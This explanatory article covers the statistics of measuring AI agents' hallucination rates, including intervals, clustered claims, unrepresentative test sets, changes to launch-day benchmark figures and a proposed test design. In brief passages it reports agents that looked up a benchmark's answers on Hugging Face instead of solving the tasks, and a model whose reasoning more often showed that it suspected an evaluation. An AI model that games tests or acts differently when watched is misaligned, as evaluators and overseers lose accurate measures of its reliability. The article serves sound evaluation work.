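The 1.6% is higher than the 1.3% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows 5% at one end. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson score or a Bayesian interval because the exact method tends to be slightly too cautious. For Astra, the upper end is about 3.1% with either the exact or the Wilson method.

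So Astra's result doesn't show that its error rate is below 1%. If errors kept appearing at 0.87%, showing that would take roughly 15,000 requests, because 0.87% is so close to 1%.

The result is also some evidence against a rate as low as 0.1%, because at that rate two or more errors in 230 responses would occur only about 2% of the time. But this holds only if the auditor was right about both errors. A single error would be easily consistent with a rate of 0.1%.

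OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks shows how large a sample such low rates require, although it measured severe misbehavior rather than hallucination. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, the monitor flagged Astra in 34 of 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73. If the tasks are independent, the 95% interval is 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so the sample is large enough to place the two models on opposite sides of 0.1%.

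### Thousands of claims, a hundred responses

An evaluator can reach 3,000 tests much faster by counting claims instead of responses, for example by checking 30 claims in each of 100 responses. But errors tend to cluster within a response, so checking ten figures in one response provides less evidence than checking one figure in each of ten responses. The rule of three assumes independent errors, so even if all 3,000 claims are true, it probably overstates the evidence for a claim-level rate below 0.1%.

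Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in each village. They correct for it with the design effect, which *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* defines as the variance of the estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have. For groups of m items,

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. At ρ = 0, an error in one claim has no connection with errors in the others. At ρ = 1, all the claims in a response are right or wrong together. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which replaces n in the rule of three.

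| Assumed correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of claims | Upper limit on the claim-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | about 1,220 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | about 770 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 9.7 | about 310 | 1% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3% |

With a correlation of only 0.1 between claims, the 3,000 claims provide about as much information as 770 independent ones, and the upper limit is about four times as high as it would be if all 3,000 were independent. These limits are approximate because the design effect measures how correlation changes the variance, not how it changes the chance of finding no errors.

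The evaluator has to assume a value for the correlation ρ, because it measures whether errors tend to occur together and a test with no errors has none to compare. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* used a correlation of about 0.05 from an Ebola vaccine trial in Guinea, because its own trial had no cases yet. An evaluator could similarly estimate ρ from errors made by an earlier version of the agent.

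*AgenticFinBench* gives some idea of how strongly Astra's problems cluster. About 100 of Astra's claims were hallucinated or unverified, and they affected 13.5% of its responses. If they had been spread independently over responses of equal length, they would have affected about 36%. Nearly all of these claims were unverified rather than false, so real errors could cluster differently. Zhou and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole questions instead of claims, so they did not have to assume a correlation.

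The bottom row of the table does not depend on any assumption about clustering. If 100 independent responses contain no errors, at most about 3% of all responses contain an error, however the false claims are distributed. An evaluator who doesn't know ρ should therefore count responses rather than individual claims.

Repeating the same questions doesn't solve the problem either, because ten runs on 300 questions produce 3,000 answers but cover only 300 requests. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values that models express, treats pooling such answers as a statistical error and recommends analyzing one average per question. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, standard errors that account for repeated questions can be more than three times as large as those that don't. A standard error three times as large means nine times the variance, so 3,000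 answers would give only as much precision as about 330 independent ones.

### Hard cases, easy cases and real requests

Even a large, independent sample supports conclusions only about the kind of requests it contains. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions (generalized accuracy). A company that advertises a low error rate needs the rate for the requests its customers send.

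A hypothetical agent answers customers' questions. About 95% of the requests are routine, and it hallucinates in 0.05% of those. The other 5% are hard, and it hallucinates in 4% of those.

| Requests in the test | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| Only hard ones | 4% |
| A random sample of real ones | 0.25% |
| Only routine ones | 0.05% |
| A random sample, after the share of hard requests rises to 20% | 0.84% |

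The test of routine requests would put the agent below the 0.1% threshold, although its real rate is 0.25%. The hard test overstates the real rate sixteenfold. As the last row shows, the rate can more than triple with no change to the agent if customers start asking harder questions.

OpenAI tested Astra on user-flagged conversations, which are hard cases, and says not to read the results as hallucination rates in production. Hard cases are still useful for comparing models, because they produce enough errors to count.

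However, a test built from one model's mistakes is biased in favor of any other model. Suppose two models are equally accurate and each fails on a different 5% of requests. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first model would have an error rate of 100% and the second 0%. If GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some of the answers that users flagged, the test may exaggerate Astra's improvement over it.

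*AgenticFinBench* is closer to ordinary use, but it isn't a random sample either. For the largest batch, Zhou and colleagues started with 14,697 requests from a 30-day period. Their first filters removed 77% of them, including 1,110 that depended on context, such as an earlier message. An agent might do worse on those, as models did in later turns of some HalluHard conversations. The filters also removed 1,974 duplicates, so a question that many people asked counts only once. If the agent gets a popular question wrong, the real rate could be much higher than the measured one.

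A public benchmark can also understate the error rate if an agent with web access finds the answers. Kapoor and colleagues examined logs from their 21,730 agent runs and found agents that had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Such an agent could score perfectly and still make frequent errors on requests whose answers nobody has published.

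An agent may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Several models had produced the original work, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Sampling Astra's answers to live requests would avoid the problem of test recognition.

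A measured rate also stops being valid when the agent changes, and the operator may not know about the change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model with a different version under the same name without notice, and that services that resell access to models could supply more heavily compressed versions by default. OpenAI removed a setting from two of its models, and several harnesses stopped working. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates of 2.6% to 7.4% on the financial requests suggest that changing the harness can change the rate even when nothing breaks.

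### Astra's rate on launch day

The published figures for Astra changed twice within about a day of its launch. Forlini reconstructed the changes in *Fortune* from archived copies of OpenAI's launch post of September 3, 2026. The first copy, from 2:23 p.m. Eastern time, and another from 3:11 p.m. both give Astra's rate on the internal hallucination benchmark as 4.2%. OpenAI had meanwhile withdrawn the post, for reasons it said were unrelated to the benchmark figures. A copy from 5:20 p.m., after the post was back online, gives 2%, and four other measures had also changed. By the following evening the rate was 4.2% again.

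OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by "a few percentage points" with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said such late changes were not unusual, because developers are often still adjusting the setup in the last days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers who pointed out that the system card omits the number of test items, said companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better figures for marketing.

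Knowing the number of items would help decide between these explanations. If OpenAI ran the test twice on separate samples of fewer than about 475 items, a difference between 4.2% and 2% could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 items, the same difference would almost certainly mean that the model, the settings or the grading had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell at the same time, which suggests a common cause, such as a different grader or set of questions. Two Anthropic models' scores on a health benchmark rose that day, so not every change favored Astra.

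OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for a benchmark on which models differ by ten percentage points. But a result that can move by a few points between runs can't support a claim of "below 1%", let alone "below 0.1%".

Chen wants companies to report what changed in an evaluation whenever they revise a result. OpenAI has since done this for some tests. For example, the system card's change log includes a September 22 correction to Astra's health scores, which OpenAI says it made because the evaluation was misconfigured.

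### A test for "below 0.1%"

Official guidance on testing agents is still developing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments until March 31, 2026, on a draft of voluntary practices for language models and agents. Princeton researchers responded in *NIST benchmark reliability*, which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. They argued that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should make reliability a separate objective. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluations, excludes agents because they raise extra questions about reliability, harness design and the setup of the test environment.

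The statistics above are enough to design a test of a claim such as "fewer than 0.1% of answers contain a hallucination", although nothing above sets a standard for such a claim. Suppose the agent's one task is to find a figure in a company's annual report, calculate its growth from the year before, and cite the page.

The smallest possible test has 3,000 answers and allows no errors, but a good agent will often fail it. A larger test that allows a few errors rejects bad agents about as reliably and passes good ones much more often.

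| True rate | Chance of passing with 3,000 answers and no errors | Chance of passing with 10,000 answers and up to 4 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 44% |
| 0.02% | 55% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 74% | 99.6% |

A developer who believes that the true rate is about 0.02% should therefore pay for the larger test, which could work as follows:

1. Publish the definition of a hallucination before the test. Here, it is any false statement, including one copied from a bad source, and any report of a check that the agent didn't make. A wrong figure, company, year or unit is a serious error, and a wrong page number is a minor one.
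2. Freeze the model version, reasoning effort, instructions, tools and harness. If any of them changes, start again.
3. Draw requests at random from the last three months of real use. Keep the misspelled, ambiguous and unanswerable ones, and leave out any that developers used to improve the agent.
4. Run each request once and keep every result. If the agent answers about 90% of requests, getting 10,000 answers takes about 11,100 requests. Abstentions and crashes lower the coverage.
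5. Have a person check every answer against the annual report and the trace. A second person checks every suspected error and a random 1,000 of the other answers.
6. Mix in 500 answers with planted errors, without telling the reviewers which they are. If the reviewers catch only 90% of these, the 10,000 answers count as 9,000, and the agent may make only three errors instead of four.
7. Publish the numbers of requests, answers, serious errors, minor errors and disputed cases, with an exact interval. If none of the errors is serious, the rate of serious errors is below about 0.03%, or slightly more if the reviewers missed some.
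8. After release, review 200 random answers a week, and repeat the full test if two or more errors turn up within four weeks.

Drawing requests one at a time in step 3 also prevents most of the clustering problem. *GYROval* cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues to explain that whether clustering matters depends on how the evaluator samples, as well as on whether similar items have similar results. If a hundred people asked about the same company, a random draw includes their requests in proportion to their share of the traffic. A random draw can't protect against a change in what people ask next month, which is one reason for step 8.

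The weekly checks can detect a large rise in the error rate but will usually miss a small one. If the rate rises to 0.5%, the 800 answers reviewed in four weeks have a 91% chance of containing at least two errors, which is enough to trigger a new test. If the rate stays at 0.05%, there is about a 6% chance of a false alarm. A rise from 0.05% to 0.1% would trigger a new test only 19% of the time, so the developer should also keep a running total of errors over many months.

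At six minutes per answer, the 11,500 reviews in steps 5 and 6 would take 1,150 hours, or about five and a half weeks for six people, plus a little time for the suspected errors. The weekly checks would add 20 hours a week. Running the agent would be cheap by comparison. At Astra's average of $0.56 per response on the financial requests, 10,000 responses would cost about $5,600.

The same test would be impractical for open-ended financial research. Astra's responses to those requests averaged 32 claims, so 10,000 responses would contain about 320,000 claims. Huang and colleagues' experts spent about 25 minutes on each research claim. At that pace, one person would need about 70 years of full-time work to review all 320,000, and more than 20 years for the smaller test with 3,000 responses.
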